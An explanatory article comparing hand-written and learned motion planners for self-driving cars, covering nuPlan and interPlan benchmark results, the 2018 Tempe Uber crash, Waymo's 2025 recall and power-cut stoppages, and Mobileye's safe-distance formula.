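Only these inputs affect the result. The formula gives −2.2 m/s² whether or not a child is standing on the kerb or the second car ahead has begun to brake. A red light has no effect either, unless another part of the program enters it as a stationary vehicle. The formula also gives −2.2 m/s² on ice, where tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.1 can slow the car at only about 1 m/s². Treiber and colleagues describe their model as collision-free, but that holds only if the car can brake as hard as the formula requires.

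### PDM-Closed and the nuPlan benchmark

A planner built around this formula beat the learned planners of the time. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested it on nuPlan, which turns 1,300 hours of recorded driving into 15-second simulations. The planner receives a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users, so there are no perception errors. Other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react according to the Intelligent Driver Model. Scores run from 0 to 100, and causing a collision usually reduces a scene's score to zero.

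The new planner, PDM-Closed, picks a route along lane centrelines and assumes that all other road users will keep their present speed and direction. It generates 15 proposals by running the Intelligent Driver Model at five target speeds, each with the car on the centreline or a metre to either side. It simulates four seconds of each proposal, scores them for safety, progress and comfort, and follows the best. If that proposal would lead to a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop.

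| Planner | Type | Other cars replay | Other cars react | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 53 | 50 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 59 | 55 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 73 | 72 | 64 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | rules | 76 | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 93 | 92 | 42 |

The two rule-based planners drove best but were worst at predicting the recorded driver's path. PlanCNN was the best learned planner in closed loop, and Dauner and colleagues suggest this may be because it doesn't receive the ego vehicle's own state. That fits the evidence that copycat policies drive worse when their inputs include the car's recent motion.

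A version of PDM-Closed with a learned component won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. The learned component made little difference to the driving because it changed only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, and nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds.

PDM-Closed had some advantage on nuPlan because it chose among proposals using a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own. In tests where the other cars react, they also follow the same formula as the planner, but this can't explain much of its lead, because it did equally well when those cars replayed recordings.

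A more important limitation is that PDM-Closed uses the same forecast of other cars for all 15 proposals, so it has no causal link from the ego vehicle's action to other cars' movement. It therefore can't make the mistake in the traffic-light example of predicting that another car will slow down because the ego vehicle brakes. But it also can't predict that a driver will make room if the ego vehicle starts to merge. PDM-Closed also can't change lanes, and Dauner and colleagues had not tested it in unfamiliar towns or new kinds of scene.

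### The same planners in altered scenes

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, first looked at where PDM-Closed did badly on nuPlan. It scored below 60% in 51 scenes. Twenty of these had simulation faults, such as a car being off the road at the start, and another eight had other vehicles behaving unrealistically. In 13 more, the planner failed in basic ways, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The rest involved collisions with pedestrians or during merges. Ordinary nuPlan scenes evidently contain few difficult interactions.

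The researchers then built interPlan, a set of 80 altered nuPlan scenes. They added roadworks, crashed vehicles, parked cars and pedestrians who step out as the ego vehicle approaches. In 30 scenes they moved the destination so that the ego vehicle had to change lanes in light, medium or heavy traffic. Some of the other drivers yield as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, and others only once it has fully merged. The learned planners had trained on ordinary nuPlan recordings, not on the altered scenes.

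The table compares the two rule-based planners with DTPP, one of the two best learned planners.

| Scenes | PDM-Closed | Intelligent Driver Model | DTPP (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nuPlan | 92 | 77 | 73 |
| All of interPlan | 42 | 31 | 25 |
| Roadworks | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Crash site | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Pedestrian stepping out | 48 | 66 | 44 |
| Moving over for a parked car | 74 | 0 | 10 |
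| Overtaking through the oncoming lane | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing lanes (average) | 62 | 61 | 37 |

PDM-Closed had the best overall score, 42, but about 23 of those points came from the 30 lane-changing scenes, where it never reached the required lane. It scored 62 on those scenes by driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. On the other five types of scene, PDM-Closed averaged 30, DTPP 18 and the plain Intelligent Driver Model 13. The written rules therefore lose much of their apparent advantage when the score depends on getting past something.

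The rule-based planners' successes match the options people had written into their rules. PDM-Closed can shift a metre sideways, which is often enough to pass a parked car but not a crash that blocks the lane. DTPP sometimes changed lanes before reaching the crashed vehicles, though nobody had given it a rule for this. There were only ten scenes of each type, so its 18 points could come from two successes. It also left the road in 40% of the lane-changing scenes, which neither PDM-Closed nor the Intelligent Driver Model ever did.

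Another planner added the missing rule by combining the Intelligent Driver Model with MOBIL, a written rule for changing lanes. It reached the required lane about half the time but collided in 20% of the lane-changing scenes, and its overall score was still 31.

### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Learned planners have improved since then. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them with PDM-Closed, using reactive traffic in both tests.

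| Planner | Type | nuPlan | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | learned by trial and error | 93.8 | no score |
| FlowDrive* | learned, with further processing of its paths | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | FlowDrive* and PDM-Closed combined | 94.2 | 54.1 |

GIGAFLOW shows that a learned planner can match the rules in ordinary scenes. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which fits the evidence from *DriveMLP* that trial and error avoids some of the faults of imitation. But nobody outside the company that owns it can run it on interPlan, so its score is little evidence of how well it handles altered scenes. The best comparable interPlan score for a purely learned planner is 38.4, from *ExecDiffuser* (2026), which is still slightly below PDM-Closed's score.

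*GRID-Planner* (2026) reports a higher score, 57.3, for its own learned planner. However, it also reports 52.9 for Diffusion Planner, more than twice the score in the table. The two tests must have differed, so the 57.3 isn't comparable to Mosaic's 54.1.

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, attribute the remaining weakness of many learned planners to their training data, which are mostly normal driving, with few aggressive cut-ins or blocked roads. They therefore train a planner against simulated drivers that learn to cause it trouble. People still set limits on those drivers, such as how many may attack at once.

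Mosaic instead leaves its two planners, FlowDrive* and PDM-Closed, unchanged. At each step, both planners propose a path. A hand-written check rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds if other road users kept their present speed and direction. A hand-written formula then scores any path that remains. If both are rejected, the car makes an emergency stop.

On nuPlan, each planner alone caused 25 collisions, and Mosaic, which combines them, caused 16. Mosaic's shared check applies at all speeds, whereas the planners' own checks worked only below 5 metres per second. Mosaic also brakes about twice as hard in an emergency, so the drop in collisions reflects stronger braking as well as better checking. On interPlan, Mosaic scored 23% more than FlowDrive* alone, which suggests that the two planners tend to fail in different scenes.

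Rule-based planners have improved too. Researchers often use Test14-hard, a set of nuPlan scenes selected because PDM-Closed did badly in them. With reacting traffic, PDM-Closed scores 75.2 on these scenes and ExecDiffuser scores about 74.6. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a rule-based planner that scores 80.5, and credits the gain to its ability to change lanes and replan its route rather than to any sophisticated reasoning. Many of the hard scenes were therefore hard mainly because PDM-Closed lacked a manoeuvre that engineers could add. They could see from the failures what was missing, but it is harder to notice the lack of a manoeuvre that no test has yet required.

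### Rules that depend on learned perception

All these planners received exact positions. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, asks whether hand-written planning still works when a network has to find the other cars first. He took UniAD, an end-to-end model with separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, and replaced only its planner, trying 16 textbook methods. Because the perception network was the same each time, differences in driving came from the planner.

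The tests took place in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and inserts extra cars. Look tuned the textbook planners on other recordings and kept the same settings for these tests. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the textbook planners did better and seven did worse, so written rules were not better overall. One of the seven barely accelerated from its starting speed.

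The best textbook planner scored 41.8. It searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then optimises the car's movement given the forecast positions of moving ones. Picking the best of 16 after the test somewhat overstates its advantage, but the gain of 9.7 points is about seven times its standard error, and a similar planner gained 9.0.

The improvement was largest with stationary cars. UniAD's planner hit them in 31 of 80 scenes and the textbook planner in 13, using the same perception network. The textbook planner has an explicit causal link from a detected stationary car to the path, whereas UniAD's planner had to learn that link from recordings in which drivers rarely come close to hitting anything. The improvement was similar with oncoming cars, but there was none with cars that steer deliberately at the ego vehicle. In one of those scenes, UniAD's planner escaped by accelerating,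 while the textbook planner drove more slowly and was hit.

In total, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the textbook planner completed the route in 31 of them. Look concludes that the planner, not perception, caused those 31 crashes. The other 151 remain ambiguous, because a better planner might have avoided some of them too. Another learned model, WA-JEPA, did better than UniAD, scoring 44.9 on the same scenes.

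### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 71 kilometres an hour.

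| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | travelling along the next lane |
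| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | bicycle | the system sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but whenever the system changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. With each new label, it therefore discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road. The system treated an object classed as "other" as stationary, and it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane.

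The system also gave pedestrians no goal, such as reaching the other side, unless they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified her as one. The NTSB concludes that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The event was unfamiliar even though Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

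Another rule then delayed emergency braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms, and the system relied on the human operator to act. If the system still couldn't avoid a crash within its braking limits, it would only slow gradually.

A rough calculation shows that the earlier mistakes mattered more than this delay. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact, and steady braking at 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped it. At 1.2 seconds, it had about 22 metres left and would have needed to brake at 8.4 metres per second squared, above the system's limit of 7. The system could also increase braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Even without the one-second delay, it could have slowed the car only from about 19 metres per second to about 15 before impact.

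The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

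Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is plausible, but engineers who know how a crash happened can nearly always write a rule that would have prevented it.

A learned predictor would not necessarily have done better. If nearly all the pedestrians in its training data crossed at crosswalks, it could have had the same gap even though no one wrote it into a rule.

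### Waymo's school buses and the San Francisco power cut

Recent failures of systems with large learned parts are harder to trace. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles because it could let them drive past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such incidents since the start of the school year, some of which happened after an earlier software update.

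Unlike the situation in Tempe, this one had been foreseen, since US traffic law clearly sets out what a driver must do. In the Atlanta incident that led regulators to open an investigation, the car first stopped and then drove around the front of the bus. Waymo said that the car could not see the bus's lights and stop sign from its position. It attributed the recall as a whole to the software but did not say whether a learned model, a written rule or the connection between them was at fault. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the cars failed to recognise the signal or recognised it and gave it too little weight.

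Many Waymo cars stopped in the street and added to the congestion when a power cut darkened much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. It announced that it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

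The procedure that failed here was designed by people, and it failed because one event affected many cars at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in a given minute. If the requests are independent, about ten arrive each minute, and 25 would be very unusual. A power cut that raises every car's chance to 20% produces about 200. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem.

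### What companies learn and what they check

Companies differ in how much of the driving they leave to learned models, and their public explanations are partly marketing. Waymo uses large learned models to identify what is relevant and a separate onboard layer to check every proposed path (see the first section).

Tesla relies most openly on learning. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, argued in 2025 that human judgement is too hard to write down as rules. He gave the example of a car choosing between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. He also argued that the boundary between perception and planning is hard to define, so information gets lost there. He did not describe what written checks, if any, apply to the network's output. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into reports that Tesla's cars had run red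 lights or entered the wrong lane while using the software, but opening an investigation does not establish a cause.

Wayve, a British company, also trains a single network to drive, mainly because detailed maps and hand-written rules need new work in every city, whereas a learned model can apply its training to new places and vehicles. NVIDIA combines the two approaches. It describes its system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end model that drives and a conventional safety system that runs in parallel as a guardrail. Its Alpamayo models, which generate an explanation before a path, use the learned approach.

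Mobileye has published the most explicit rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which its researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argued that proving safety from mileage alone would take about 30 billion miles, and that a company might have to start again after each software change. They instead define dangerous situations mathematically and require the car to respond properly to them, whatever method chose its path. Mobileye has also objected that imitation teaches a car what drivers commonly do, such as rolling through stop signs, even when the correct behaviour is rarer.

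For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2c)

where v is the follower's speed, u the speed of the car ahead, ρ the response time and a the most the follower might accelerate during that time. The follower must then brake at a rate of at least b, while the car ahead might brake at up to c. For the two cars in the first example, at 15 and 10 metres per second, take illustrative values of 0.5 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and c. The safe distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 6.25 = 33.5 metres. The actual gap is 30, so the car has to brake.

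Unlike the Intelligent Driver Model, this rule includes how hard each car can brake, so it can account for ice if it has the right values. If both cars can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, the safe distance rises to about 86 metres. If a car keeps using the dry-road values, 40 metres will count as safe.

The rule also depends on where perception and prediction place other road users. In Tempe, a check on the distance ahead would not have triggered until about 1.5 seconds before impact, because until then the system placed the pedestrian outside the car's path.
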